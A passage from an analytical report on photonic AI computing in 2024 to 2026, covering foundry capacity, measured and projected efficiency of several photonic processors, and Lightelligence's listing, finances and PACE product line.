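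By November, Tower was extending its contracts through 2029. Chief executive Russell Ellwanger had already said the company's $3.6 billion revenue target for 2028 was "fully spoken for by our customers", according to Calcalist.

GlobalFoundries has more than 50 photonic customers, including seven of the ten largest makers of optical transceivers. Customers are paying in advance for silicon germanium, a material used in the amplifiers and drivers of optical links. The company plans to triple its photonic capacity in 2027 to meet demand in 2028 and beyond. K.C. Hsu, a TSMC vice president, expects silicon photonics to pass 50% of its market in 2027 because AI data centres need so many transceivers (Han (2026), in *TSMC sees SiPh going mainstream in 2027*).

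A computing start-up needs very little of this capacity. A 12-inch wafer holds roughly 600 chips of 100 square millimetres, so a batch of 25 wafers would yield up to 15,000, more than most of these companies could sell in a year. Foundries can fit in such orders, and the current expansion should eventually create some spare capacity. The foundry's engineers' time is probably scarcer. A team that has to deliver $1.3 billion of link chips has little time to develop a phase shifter for a customer who wants 25 wafers. A delay of a few months also costs the start-up more than the foundry, because the start-up has to pay its staff while it waits.

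### Suppliers that invest and compete

Several companies in this market are supplier, investor and rival at once. Intel's venture arm backs Salience Labs, and Intel has invested in Ayar Labs. Intel also runs a foundry and is developing an optical link chip that would compete with Ayar's. UMC owns part of HyperLight and is exploring the same material as HyperLight for its own platform. MediaTek invests in Ayar, designs engines with it and presumably hopes to sell them to its own customers.

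GlobalFoundries is the most important of these foundries to Lightmatter, which has used it for both Envise and Passage. Since May 2026 GlobalFoundries has also offered SCALE, a ready-made optical engine that does some of the same work as Passage. It designs SCALE to be adapted to each customer and has an interest in keeping Lightmatter's orders, so SCALE and Passage may coexist. But customers who want optics beside a processor can now go directly to the foundry.

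An investor that also makes chips can give a start-up access to tools and production, and UMC has more reason to develop lithium niobate if it owns part of a company that needs it. But a foundry also sees its customers' designs, schedules and yields before other companies do. Contracts normally forbid it from using this information, but it still knows which kinds of product are selling.

The US government has also become a shareholder in GlobalFoundries. Johansen reports that the government will own about 7% once the company completes all its agreements, and that $955 million from an earlier federal award will now go towards photonics, silicon germanium and packaging at the company's American factories. This makes GlobalFoundries less likely to abandon photonics for lack of money.

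None of these foundries has announced a photonic multiplier, and this is the one protection computing companies have against competition from them. A company that moves into optical links, as Lightmatter did, gets components and packaging designed for what it sells, but it also enters the business its suppliers most want for themselves.

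## Complete photonic processors and their measured results, 2024 to 2026

On 9 April 2025 Nature published measurements of two photonic computers built by start-ups, Lightmatter's processor and Lightelligence's PACE. Both had their own converters and control chips, whereas most earlier experiments relied on laboratory instruments. Until then, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, photonic processors had been limited to simple demonstrations and could not run advanced AI models. Microsoft and several universities have since described other machines. Some have much higher headline figures, but most of their efficiency figures were calculated for machines that nobody has built yet.

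### Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter's processor has six chips in one package. Four are photonic tensor cores that each multiply by a 128 × 128 matrix, and the other two contain the digital control logic. Lightmatter mounted the package on a card that fits a standard computer slot.

Only part of each multiplication happens in light. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, who built a competing design, write in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (2026) that modulators encode the inputs as light but the circuit adds up the products electronically. The nonlinear steps are also electronic.

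The numbers in a neural network can differ in size by factors of thousands, but an analog signal has a limited number of distinguishable levels. Standard floating-point arithmetic handles this range of sizes by storing an exponent, or scale, with every number. Lightmatter's format, adaptive block floating point, uses one scale for a whole block of numbers.

Suppose a converter accepts only whole numbers from −7 to 7, and a block contains 0.0021, 0.0014, −0.0006 and 0.0003. In units of 0.0003 these are 7, 4.67, −2 and 1, so the converter receives 7, 5, −2 and 1. The analog circuit works with these whole numbers, and digital logic multiplies the result by 0.0003. If the numbers in the block were a thousand times larger, they would use the same levels with a scale of 0.3. The processor can also amplify weak results before a converter reads them, so rounding loses less detail. The format is less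 accurate when one number in a block is far larger than the rest, because the small ones then round to zero.

Lightmatter measures the processor's speed in 16-bit operations, but the 16 bits refer to the number format, not the precision of the analog signals. In *The physics of optical computing*, McMahon (2023) considers it difficult for any analog computer to achieve more than 10 effective bits.

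The processor ran ResNet image-recognition networks, the language model BERT, and reinforcement-learning models, which learn by trial and error. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining. If the digital version classified 95% of the photographs correctly, the processor would classify about 93% correctly. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports these results. Its authors all work for Lightelligence, a rival of the processor's maker, so they have little reason to exaggerate its performance, though they have an interest in making photonic computing look mature.

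The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second (TOPS), using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. Its four cores together hold 65,536 weights, so each core completes about 500 million matrix-vector multiplications a second. At 79.6 watts in total, the efficiency is 0.82 TOPS per watt, or 2.4 pJ per multiply-accumulate, which is above the digital range of 0.1 to 1 pJ. Only 2% of the power is light, so reducing optical losses would save very little directly.

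It is unclear whether the 78 watts include the lasers' electricity. If they don't, and the lasers turn a tenth of their electricity into light, the lasers add 16 watts and the efficiency falls to 0.70 TOPS per watt, which would not change the overall result much.

In a larger matrix, each converter would serve more multiplications. Physics World reports that Lightmatter's team thinks the architecture could grow to 512 × 512 units on a single chip. Each current core measures 14 × 24.96 millimetres, or about 350 square millimetres, including its analog electronics. At that density, a 512 × 512 core would need about 5,600 square millimetres, more than six times the area that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. To fit the core on one chip, Lightmatter would have to pack the components far more tightly.

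### PACE and the Ising problem

Lightelligence designed PACE for short delays rather than high throughput. The version described in Nature has a 64 × 64 matrix, a clock speed of up to 1 GHz and more than 16,000 photonic components, compared with about 12,000 in the company's 2021 announcement. A control chip made on a 28-nanometre process sits in the same package.

One matrix-vector multiplication on the newer PACE takes 3 nanoseconds. In the first PACE, input values go from on-chip memory through digital-to-analog converters to the optical modulators, according to Lightelligence's product page, *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine*. The page gives the delay of the optical calculation as 150 picoseconds. If the newer version is similar, the optics account for 5% of the 3 nanoseconds and the electronics for the rest.

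PACE achieves 7.61 effective bits on average, or an error of about 0.5% of the range. To reach this precision, the engineers measured which converter setting produces each value, stored the settings in lookup tables, and controlled the chip's temperature with a thermoelectric cooler. The chip uses only the brightness of its beams, not their interference, so it doesn't depend on precise phases as MIT's interferometer mesh did. Liu and colleagues say this simplifies calibration and makes the chip less sensitive to temperature.

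The main demonstration was again an Ising problem, the search for the best combination of +1s and −1s. Suppose three people, A, B and C, have to split into two teams. None of them get on, and A and B get on worst of all. A weight of −2 links A and B, and weights of −1 link C to each of them. The algorithm multiplies the current values by the weights and gives each variable the sign of its result:

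| Step | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Weighted sums | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| New values | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Weighted sums | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| New values | +1 | +1 | +1 |

All three keep changing teams together, so the algorithm never finds a solution. Random noise can break the cycle. If noise of +4 changes B's first sum from −3 to +1, B stays while A and C move. A and B are then on different teams, which is the best possible result. C's next sum is 0, since C is equally unhappy on either team.

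*Heuristic recurrent algorithms for photonic Ising machines*, the 2020 paper that introduced the algorithm, reports that it works better with some noise, which makes it unusually well suited to an analog chip. PACE's operators adjust the noise through the laser power and the amplifiers that read the detectors.

Each step has to wait for the previous one, so a thousand steps of 3 nanoseconds take 3 microseconds. A GPU is fast when it has a lot of work to do at once, but it takes a long time to start even a tiny job. In *Analog Optical Inference on Million-Record Mortgage Data*, Berloff, Koptev and Malkov (2026) measured 39 microseconds for one pass through a very small network on Nvidia's RTX 5090, most of it due to this overhead. Waiting also lowers PACE's throughput. At one multiplication every 3 nanoseconds, it performs 2.7 TOPS, a third of what it could do if it started one every nanosecond.

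Hua, Divita, Yu and colleagues (2025) stress in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* that these solvers' performance depends heavily on latency. Liu and colleagues write that PACE solved its problems about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs.

A dedicated electronic circuit would be a harder test for PACE than a GPU. The 2020 paper also reports a test of the algorithm on a programmable digital chip, which took 63 nanoseconds per step for 100 variables. PACE is 21 times faster per step, but with only 64 variables. Since the variables are all +1 or −1, a digital chip needs only additions and subtractions, and it can add 64 numbers in six rounds by adding them in pairs. A custom digital chip could probably finish a step in a few nanoseconds too. PACE therefore shows that a photonic chip can be precise and respond quickly, but the comparison with GPUs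 provides little evidence about whether light was necessary.

### Microsoft's analog optical computer

Microsoft's machine avoids most conversions by keeping the signal analog until the end. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. Sixteen tiny light-emitting diodes (LEDs) represent the current values by their brightness.
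2. Lenses spread the light of each LED along a row of a light modulator, where groups of pixels hold the weights.
3. More lenses gather the light from each column onto one of 16 photodetectors, which adds up the products.
4. Analog circuits apply the nonlinear function, add the input and part of the previous values, and drive the LEDs again.

The first three steps closely resemble the multiplier that Goodman and colleagues described in 1980. A second modulator handles negative weights. Each trip around the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, and converters read the result only after the values have settled.

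For neural networks, the loop follows the rule

s_next = αs + βW tanh(s) + b + x

Here, s is the list of 16 values, W is the weight matrix, b is a trained constant, x is the input, and α and β are gains. The tanh function limits large values. The answer is the fixed point, the value of s that the loop no longer changes.

Searching for a fixed point makes the machine more tolerant of noise. Take the simplified rule s_next = 0.5s + 1, which settles at 2. If noise pushes the value up to 2.4, the next two rounds give 2.2 and 2.1, halving the error each time. Even with fresh random noise in every round, the final error is only about 15% larger than the noise of one round. In nine separate layers without this correction, independent errors would add up to three times the noise of one layer.

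The drawback is that the machine runs only networks designed to settle in this way. In *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025), Microsoft's team acknowledges that the machine is not a general-purpose computer but notes that the same hardware handles both neural networks and optimization.

The hardware holds a 16 × 16 matrix of 9-bit weights. Its multiplications are less precise than the weights, with a mean squared error of 0.0055, or a typical error of about 0.07. If the output range is 1 to 2 units wide, that is roughly 4 to 5 effective bits. The team reached a total of 4,096 weights by running 16 small networks one after another.

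On images of handwritten digits and clothing, the machine assigned the same label as its digital simulation 99.8% of the time, and it was slightly more accurate than a simple network of the same size. However, only 15% of the multiplication was optical. Digital arithmetic first reduced each image from 784 numbers to 16, which takes 12,544 MACs, nine trips around the analog loop took 2,304, and digital arithmetic then converted the answer into ten scores, which takes another 160. The loop settles in about 180 nanoseconds, but the team then sampled the result for 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise.

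The machine also reproduced two curves, which is harder because small errors show directly in the output. The team had to average up to 11 runs to reproduce them.

The optimization tests were small as well:

- In medical imaging, the machine reconstructed one line of a 32 × 32 test image with 12 of 32 measurements missing. The mean squared error was 0.008, compared with 0.079 for a simpler method.
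- In finance, it found the best way to settle 46 transactions among 37 parties, a problem with 41 variables after simplification.
- On smaller settlement problems based on real data, it succeeded every time, while quantum hardware had succeeded 40 to 60% of the time.

The larger problems had to be split into pieces with seven variables each. The smaller settlement problems had eight yes-or-no variables, which have only 256 combinations, and any computer can check those almost instantly. The comparison with quantum hardware is therefore not very informative.

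The most impressive optimization results came from the simulation, which ran on an Nvidia GPU. It reconstructed a brain scan with more than 200,000 variables, and on standard test problems it was up to a thousand times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. For two problems, it found better solutions than anyone had before. These results are good evidence for Microsoft's algorithm, which customers could use without buying an optical computer.

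The efficiency of 500 TOPS per watt is also a projection. It assumes 25 modules with a total of 100 million weights, running at 2 GHz and using 800 watts. The present LEDs reach only 200 MHz. At two operations per weight, the projected machine would perform 400,000 TOPS. The existing one performs 512 operations every 20 nanoseconds, or about 0.026 TOPS, so the projected machine would be some 15 million times faster. Kalinin and colleagues argue that manufacturers already produce all the types of components the design needs, and that LED light is easier to work with than laser light because the path lengths don't have to match to a fraction of a wavelength. They describe shrinking the optics to modules of about 4 centimetres as a challenge.

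Berloff and colleagues tested the approach on a more practical task, predicting which of 190,607 US mortgage applications had been approved. They used the simulation, not the hardware:

| Model | Weights and other parameters | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | about 31,500 | 97.9% |
| Small digital network | 5,378 | 97.2% |
| Microsoft's design, 16 channels | 5,126 | 94.6% |
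| Microsoft's design, 48 channels | 21,510 | 95.1% |

Simulating the hardware's measured defects did not reduce accuracy. Tripling the number of channels raised accuracy by only half a percentage point, so Berloff and colleagues mainly blame the network's design, which reuses one small matrix where an ordinary network has several different layers. However, they tested only two channel counts, and the models also received their data in different forms.

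The optical loop would take an estimated 0.72 microseconds per application, compared with 11.8 microseconds for the small digital network on an ordinary processor. This estimate excludes the digital steps before and after the loop. When the ordinary processor handles many applications together, it takes 0.31 microseconds for each, so the optical machine has an advantage only when a single answer is needed quickly.

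### MIT's single-chip network

Saumil Bandyopadhyay's team at MIT went further by keeping the signal in light from one layer to the next. The team posted its results in 2022 and published the final version in Nature Photonics in December 2024. Lightmatter's Nicholas Harris and Darius Bunandar co-wrote the paper, as did Matthew Streshinsky, the chief executive of Enosemi, which AMD bought in May 2025.

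*Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues, 2022) describes a chip with three 6 × 6 interferometer meshes and nonlinear optical units between them. The paper reports 92.7% accuracy on a vowel-recognition task, the same as a digital model with the same number of weights. MIT's 2017 vowel experiment was 15 percentage points less accurate than its digital counterpart.

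Better calibration was one reason. The team programmed 500 random matrices into a mesh and measured how closely each result matched the intended matrix, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.900 with the standard settings and 0.987 after software corrected for faulty components, losses and stray heat.

The team also trained the network on the chip itself. At each step, a computer moved all 132 adjustable settings slightly up or down at random, and the chip processed the training data again. The computer then moved the settings further in that direction if the errors decreased, or the other way if they increased. The training therefore accounted for the chip's defects. Each trial tests only one random direction, so the method would probably need far more trials for a network with millions of weights.

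Light passes through 91 components in a row, and a tenth of it reaches the end. Each component loses less than 0.1 decibels, which is very good, but the losses add up to 7.5 decibels across the circuit, not counting the loss where the fibre meets the chip. Ten times as many components in a row, roughly what meshes with 64 channels would need, would lose 75 decibels and let through only about 3 parts in 100 million of the light.

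The team reports that each nonlinear step uses 30 femtojoules. This figure covers only the operation of the nonlinear unit, not the whole system with its lasers, heaters and converters. The team expects future versions to reach femtojoule efficiency for the whole calculation.

### A photonic crossbar in a rack

Meyer and colleagues, from Heidelberg University, Volkswagen and the laser company Enlightra, built a machine that is easier for other people to use because it fits in a standard 19-inch rack and runs networks written in PyTorch. They had the photonic chip made in a shared run on imec's iSiPP50G process, mostly using parts from the process's design kit.

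The chip is a crossbar with nine inputs and three outputs, much like the one from Oxford and Münster. Its weights are set by modulators instead of phase-change material, so it needs no unusual materials. It sums the products optically, whereas Lightmatter's processor and PACE sum them electronically.

In a single measurement, the typical error was 19.4% of the size of the correct output. Averaging four measurements reduced it to 10.9%, close to the halving expected for random noise. With more averaging, the error levelled off at about 3%. The team attributes this remaining error mainly to inaccurate weights.

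| Task | Single measurement | Average of four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 91% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (400 photographs) | – | 72.0% |

The photonic chip did 97.5% of the computation for the first network and 99% for the second. The team trained both networks with added noise but did not tune them to this particular chip. When the team computed only the last layer of the photograph network digitally, the network's accuracy rose by 6 percentage points, because that layer combines results from hundreds of small blocks and any systematic error accumulates.

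Loading a new set of weights takes 62 milliseconds. The photograph network has about 212,000 weights and the chip holds 27 at a time, so running the network requires at least 7,845 loads. The loading alone takes about eight minutes, regardless of how many photographs the chip processes between loads. Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the delay to slow control electronics rather than the modulators, and say the machine is meant to keep its weights for long periods. Keeping the weights fixed is reasonable for a larger chip, but almost any useful network needs more than 27.

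They project a total power of 2.5 watts at 1 billion inputs a second, or 0.022 TOPS per watt, about a fortieth of the efficiency of Lightmatter's processor. They expect efficiency to improve with size, as more multiplications share each converter. With the same power per input and output, a 32 × 32 version would reach about 0.15 TOPS per watt. Matching Lightmatter would take a matrix about 170 units wide, and splitting the light that many ways would leave very little at each detector.

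### The homodyne processor

The machine with the highest claimed speed doesn't store its weights at all. Inputs and weights both arrive as rapid streams of light. Suppose two light waves have amplitudes a and b. A splitter mixes them so that one detector receives their sum and another receives their difference. Detectors measure power, the square of the amplitude, so subtracting the second signal from the first gives

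(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

If a is 3 and b is 2, this is (3 + 2)² − (3 − 2)² = 25 − 1 = 24, four times the product. The method, called homodyne detection, also gives the right sign for negative numbers. The detectors add up the products over time, so one pair can compute a complete weighted sum.

Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS*, arranged these units in a 256 × 256 grid. Each row shares one stream and each column shares another, so a full grid needs 512 modulators instead of 65,536. Each converted input or weight is used by up to 256 units. The full benefit requires many vectors that use the same weights, because a single vector would occupy only one line of the grid.

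The team measured 7-bit precision on an 8 × 8 section at 120 billion symbols a second, and 6-bit precision across 256 × 100 units at 20 to 128 billion. If all 25,600 units worked at once, each performing two operations per symbol, they would reach 1,024 TOPS at 20 billion symbols a second and about 6,550 TOPS at 128 billion. Sending separate data to all 256 rows and 100 columns would require 356 transmitters, but the system has 64. Those could supply at most a 32 × 32 section, which would perform 41 to 262 TOPS.

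Hamerly (2026) is more cautious in *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor*, calling 1,000 TOPS a "potential" throughput. He co-wrote the original paper and works for Opticore, a Californian start-up that is developing the design. He reports that all the components in the 256 × 100 section worked, which is an impressive manufacturing result. The team tested the system with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, and reports that the system generated accurate tokens.

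In a companion paper, *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation*, Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) examine the precision of a single unit in more detail. High speeds distort the signal, so they measured how strongly the device weakens or boosts each frequency and adjusted the input to compensate. At 40 billion symbols a second, this cut the error from 6.0% to 1.6%. At 128 billion, the error was 4.0%, or about 6 bits including the sign bit. The unit processed an image of a handwritten digit in 6 nanoseconds and classified 92.2% of 102 images correctly, compared with 95.1% for a digital computer.

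In the same paper, the optical hardware produces 12-bit results through repeated correction, much like the Peking University memory chip, with a digital computer doing the precise step. The team used this method to calculate how electric charge spreads along a thin wire, a problem with a 100 × 100 matrix.

The main paper gives an efficiency of 330 TOPS per watt, which relies on sharing the converters among very many units. The companion paper gives only about 3 TOPS per watt with converters, and about 200 if they could be removed. Both papers may be correct, since they describe systems of different sizes, but the gap shows how much of the claimed efficiency depends on running the whole grid at full speed.

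### Which efficiency figures cover a whole machine

Published efficiencies range from 0.022 to 500 TOPS per watt. The highest are for machines or operating conditions that the teams have not demonstrated.

| Machine | Matrix size | Precision | TOPS per watt | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightmatter | Four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit block format | 0.82 | Measured electrical and optical power |
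| PACE | 64 × 64 | 7.61 bits | 2.38 | Processor with lasers |
| Microsoft | 16 × 16 | 9-bit weights | 500 | Projection for 25 modules with 4 million weights each |
| MIT | Three of 6 × 6 | 0.987 match to target matrix | – | Energy of the nonlinear units only |
| Rack-mounted crossbar | 9 × 3 | 11% error after averaging | 0.022 | Projected total, including converters |
| Homodyne processor | 256 × 256, of which 256 × 100 tested | 6 bits | 330 | Calculation for massive parallel operation |

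*A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) reports a peak of 51.2 TOPS for a 16 × 16 matrix with two wavelengths, and an efficiency of 47.6 TOPS per watt. The efficiency figure assumes a rate of 50 billion symbols a second and an estimated electrical load.

Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues (2026) criticize both kinds of figure in *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores*. They note that the field has not agreed on which power draws to count. They also find that published totals of 164 and 262 TOPS, for chips that combine many wavelengths, many light paths and high speeds, assume that every path works at once. In the experiments, the teams that reported these totals drove one input modulator and one weight modulator and switched them from path to path.

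Their own model of such a chip includes lasers, amplifiers, converters, noise and interference between wavelengths. With present components, the best design achieves 3.9 TOPS per watt at 2 bits of precision but only 1.4 at 4 bits. Morison and colleagues conclude that better amplifiers and lower coupling losses would help more than extra wavelengths or higher speeds. The model covers only this type of chip, so it doesn't rule out the homodyne projection. But it shows how far estimated efficiency can fall when a calculation includes these components and effects.

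Morison and colleagues credit the PACE and Lightmatter teams with reporting power for whole systems on real tasks. They add that neither machine uses several wavelengths to calculate in parallel, although this is one of the main advantages of light over electricity. McMahon argues in a review that an optical computer will probably have to combine several such advantages to beat electronics. Liu and colleagues at Lightelligence defend the simpler approach because it works with existing manufacturing and packaging. They expect most of the improvement to come from larger matrices and denser packaging, but concede that noise, optical loss, yield and the lack of suitable software remain obstacles.

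## Companies selling or promising photonic processors in 2026

Lightelligence, the maker of PACE, is the easiest of these companies to judge because it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in April 2026 and must now publish its accounts. Its optical computing business brought in RMB 19.08 million, less than $3 million, in the first half of the year. The German company Q.ANT has put processors into a supercomputing centre and a cloud company's pilot. Neurophos, Lumai and Arago have raised money by promising far faster or more efficient machines.

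### Lightelligence's shares

Lightelligence, formally Shanghai Xizhi Technology, sold its shares at HK$183.20 each. They closed at HK$886 on 28 April, their first day of trading, which valued the company at HK$81.5 billion (Li, 2026, *Lightelligence jumps 383% on Hong Kong debut*). That was more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. The company had sold only about a seventh of its shares, and prices can swing sharply when so few are available to trade.

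The shares later climbed as high as HK$1,050, but by 25 September they had fallen to HK$299.40 (Google Finance's *Shanghai Xizhi Technology Co Ltd* (2026)). On 2 December the company announced that it would sell 4 million new shares at HK$198.50, 13.47% below the previous day's close. 信報財經新聞's *異動股丨曦智科技挫一成 折讓13%配股籌近8億* reports that the sale would raise HK$782 million after costs, about half of which would go to developing optical links and the next processor, PACE 3. A day later the shares traded at HK$210, according to 中金在线's *港股异动* (2026). This was 15% above the initial offer price but 76% below the first day's close.

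In November the company hired a securities firm to prepare a second listing in mainland China, but its board had not yet approved the listing plan (信報財經新聞's *曦智科技就A股上市訂立輔導協議*).

### What customers pay for

In news reports of the listing, Li called Lightelligence an optical computing supplier, while Caixin Global's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) put its data links first. The accounts support the second description, since links brought in 76% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

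In 2023, by contrast, practically all of Lightelligence's revenue must have come from computing, since the company dates the start of its link business to 2024 in the financial chapter of its draft listing document (Lightelligence, 2026). The 2025 figures below come from Futu's *XIZHI TECH-P (01879) Revenue Breakdown Overview*.

| Revenue, RMB million | Optical links | Optical computing | Computing's share |
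| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | – | 38.2 | 100% |
| 2024 | 47.0 | 13.2 | 22% |
| 2025 | 84.3 | 22.1 | 21% |
| First half of 2026 | 60.7 | 19.1 | 24% |

Shanghai Xizhi Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that computing revenue rose 313% from the first half of 2025. But if the second half of 2026 only matches the first, computing revenue for the year will just return to its 2023 level. The mix has improved, though, with hardware making up 97% of computing revenue in the first half of 2026 and development work for other organizations making up a smaller share than before.

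Most of the buyers are universities and research institutes. The business chapter of Lightelligence's listing document (2026) describes one unusually large order, a PACE 2 "cluster" for a Shanghai blockchain research institute. The cluster, a single server with several PACE 2 cards, cost RMB 11.86 million and accounted for more than half of the company's computing revenue in 2025. Framework agreements and letters of intent for 2026 and 2027 total RMB 445 million, but only RMB 20 million of this is for optical computing, and some of the agreements are not binding.

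Lightelligence also uses the term "optical computing" broadly, applying it to OptiHummingbird, a card in which light only carries data between electronic processor cores. The company doesn't disclose how much of its optical computing revenue comes from OptiHummingbird, but attributes that revenue's growth in 2026 to PACE 2 and Gazelle, a small evaluation kit.

### Losses and the "pre-commercial" warning

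Hong Kong lets some technology companies list before they have much revenue, as long as they warn investors. Lightelligence therefore states in its interim results that it is a "Pre-Commercial Company" and may never reach the HK$250 million in annual revenue that the exchange normally requires. At its pace in the first half of 2026, it would fall short, even counting revenue from its links. Lightelligence expects to pass the threshold in 2027.

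The company lost RMB 3.26 billion in the half-year on revenue of RMB 80 million. Most of the loss, RMB 2.92 billion, is an accounting entry. The special shares that early investors held rose in value before the listing, and accounting rules treat this rise as a loss for the company. Excluding this entry, share-based pay and listing costs, the loss was RMB 147 million. Research and development cost RMB 350 million, more than four times the revenue. Other income, which includes government grants, was RMB 121 million, also more than revenue.

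Lightelligence held RMB 2.86 billion at the end of June, and its operations had used RMB 188 million in the previous six months. At that rate the money would last more than seven years, so the company can afford to develop PACE 3 and probably a successor even if few customers buy its current processors. Mythic had no such reserve when its first analog chip failed to bring in revenue.

### PACE 2

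PACE 2, launched in March 2025, is a card that plugs into an ordinary server. It multiplies in much the same way as PACE. Separate lasers supply light through fibres, and modulators set the brightness of 128 beams to represent the input numbers. The light passes through a grid of programmable elements that hold the matrix, and detectors turn the results into electrical signals. An electronic chip beneath the optics controls them and does the remaining calculations.

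| | PACE | PACE 2 | PACE 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | December 2021 | March 2025 | Samples planned by mid-2027 |
| Optical matrix | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 |
| Photonic devices | More than 16,000 | More than 40,000 | Not announced |
| Main purpose | Ising problems | Image recognition and Ising problems | Large language models |

Lightelligence's *PACE 2* product page lists a peak speed of 32 TOPS for the optical part. Multiplying a vector by a 128 × 128 matrix takes 32,768 operations, or 32.8 trillion a second at 1 GHz, so the optical part reaches this peak only if it performs a new multiplication in every clock cycle. The electronic chip can perform another 32 TOPS by itself, so a user who runs a neural network on the card can't tell from the result how much of the computation was optical. The page doesn't give the card's power consumption, so its efficiency can't be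 compared with the 2.38 TOPS per watt measured for PACE.

The optical part accepts 4-bit inputs (16 levels) and delivers 8-bit outputs (256 levels). If the weights also have 4 bits, a sum of 128 products can be anything from 0 to 28,800, so each output level represents more than a hundred possible sums. Many image-recognition networks still work at this precision after some retraining, but the output range is narrow for a language model.

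Lightelligence says that PACE 2 can run ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and the language model Llama 2. Even the smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion weights, while the optical matrix holds 16,384, so the card would have to load about 427,000 blocks of weights to produce each token. The multiplications themselves would take only 0.4 milliseconds per token, but if loading each block took a microsecond, loading would add 0.4 seconds, a thousand times as long. The card's electronics could do some of this work, but then the optics would contribute less. Running Llama 2 is a useful test of the software, but it doesn't make PACE 2 a practical language-model processor.

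Frost & Sullivan, a research firm, ranks Lightelligence first in the world by the number of optical computing chips shipped so far, according to KrASIA's *Lightelligence nears Hong Kong IPO with optical AI infrastructure push*. Lightelligence's revenue is so low that it can't have shipped very many chips.

### LightCube and Gazelle

In July 2026 Lightelligence launched LightCube, a compact computer built around PACE 2. The company first used it for access control at its own offices. Hundreds of employees use the system, which must be nearly all of the 249 the company had at the end of June. Lightelligence calls LightCube the first product to run optical computing stably over a long period in frequent everyday use.

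The office door system is some evidence that LightCube is reliable, because analog optics drift with temperature and the system has to work every morning without an engineer to recalibrate it. It is not evidence of an advantage in speed or energy, since a cheap digital chip can easily decide whom to let into an office. Lightelligence is also both the manufacturer and the user, so it can fix problems that an outside customer would complain about. The company plans to use LightCube next for AI models that help its engineers design chips, which is also an internal use.

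Gazelle, the evaluation kit, has an optical matrix of only 2 × 8. Lightelligence sells it for teaching and research, and supplied it with a simulator for a Chinese student competition in 2026. About 150 teams from more than 60 universities entered the optical-chip category. Such kits won't bring in much money, but they may help more people learn to program these chips, which hardly anyone knows how to do.

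### PACE 3

Lightelligence expects PACE 3 to be its first processor to sell in large numbers. In April 2026, the company was still designing the chip's logic. By August, it had sent both the photonic chip and its companion electronic chip to be made, and had received the photonic chip back from the factory. It still has to package the two chips together and test the whole system. In April, it planned to give customers engineering samples by the middle of 2027.

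Lightelligence designed the photonic chip and hired an outside firm to help build the electronic one. Outside engineers make up about two fifths of the people on the project. The electronic chip will handle number formats from 4 to 16 bits, including floating-point. The package will also contain fast memory and optical links to other PACE 3 chips.

The company is aiming PACE 3 at decoding, the stage in which a language model generates its answer one token at a time. It chose this stage because users notice delays there, and a photonic chip can multiply with very little delay. But for a single user, decoding uses each weight only once per token, which is the worst case for a processor that reloads its weights. Even with the larger matrix, the processor would have to load about 107,000 blocks of weights per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

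Fetching the weights causes most of the delay, as it does in EnCharge's chip. This is presumably why Lightelligence prioritized memory in the design. The optical part can make a clear difference only if the system answers many users at once, but larger batches also lengthen the wait that PACE 3 is meant to reduce. Tests of the complete system will be much more informative than the size of its matrix.

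### Forecasts of the market

Frost & Sullivan, which supplied the market estimates in Lightelligence's listing document, puts sales of optical computing products in China at RMB 63.7 million in 2025. Lightelligence's share was RMB 20.2 million, about a third. The table compares the forecast for these products with the forecast for optical links that join processors into a single tightly connected cluster.

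| China, RMB million | Optical computing products | Optical links within clusters | Links as a multiple of computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 63.7 | 5,700 | 89 |
| 2030 | 1,461.6 | 180,500 | 123 |
| 2031 | 2,546.3 | 270,400 | 106 |
| 2036 | 34,758.9 | – | – |

The computing forecast implies growth of about 546-fold in eleven years, but that rate means little because the starting point is so small. The blockchain institute's server alone was equal to almost a fifth of the Chinese market in 2025. Even if the forecast is right, the market for links will grow faster than the market for computing until 2030. But the market for links is difficult for Lightelligence. Caixin Global reports that Huawei had 98.4% of it in 2025, while Lightelligence, the largest independent supplier, had 1.4%.

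Frost & Sullivan expects optical chips to make up 20% of China's AI inference chips by 2040, up from less than 0.5% in 2025. Lightelligence doesn't expect optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale until after about 2035, so by its timetable, people who bought its shares in 2026 for optical computing will have to wait about ten years.

### Q.ANT's lithium niobate chips

Q.ANT makes its processors from thin films of lithium niobate, a crystal in which a voltage changes how fast light travels. In an interferometer, the voltage therefore controls how much light comes out. Two interferometers in a row can multiply two numbers. If the first lets through 80% of the light and the second lets through half of what arrives, 40% of the original light comes out (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). A detector that collects the light from several such pairs adds up the products.

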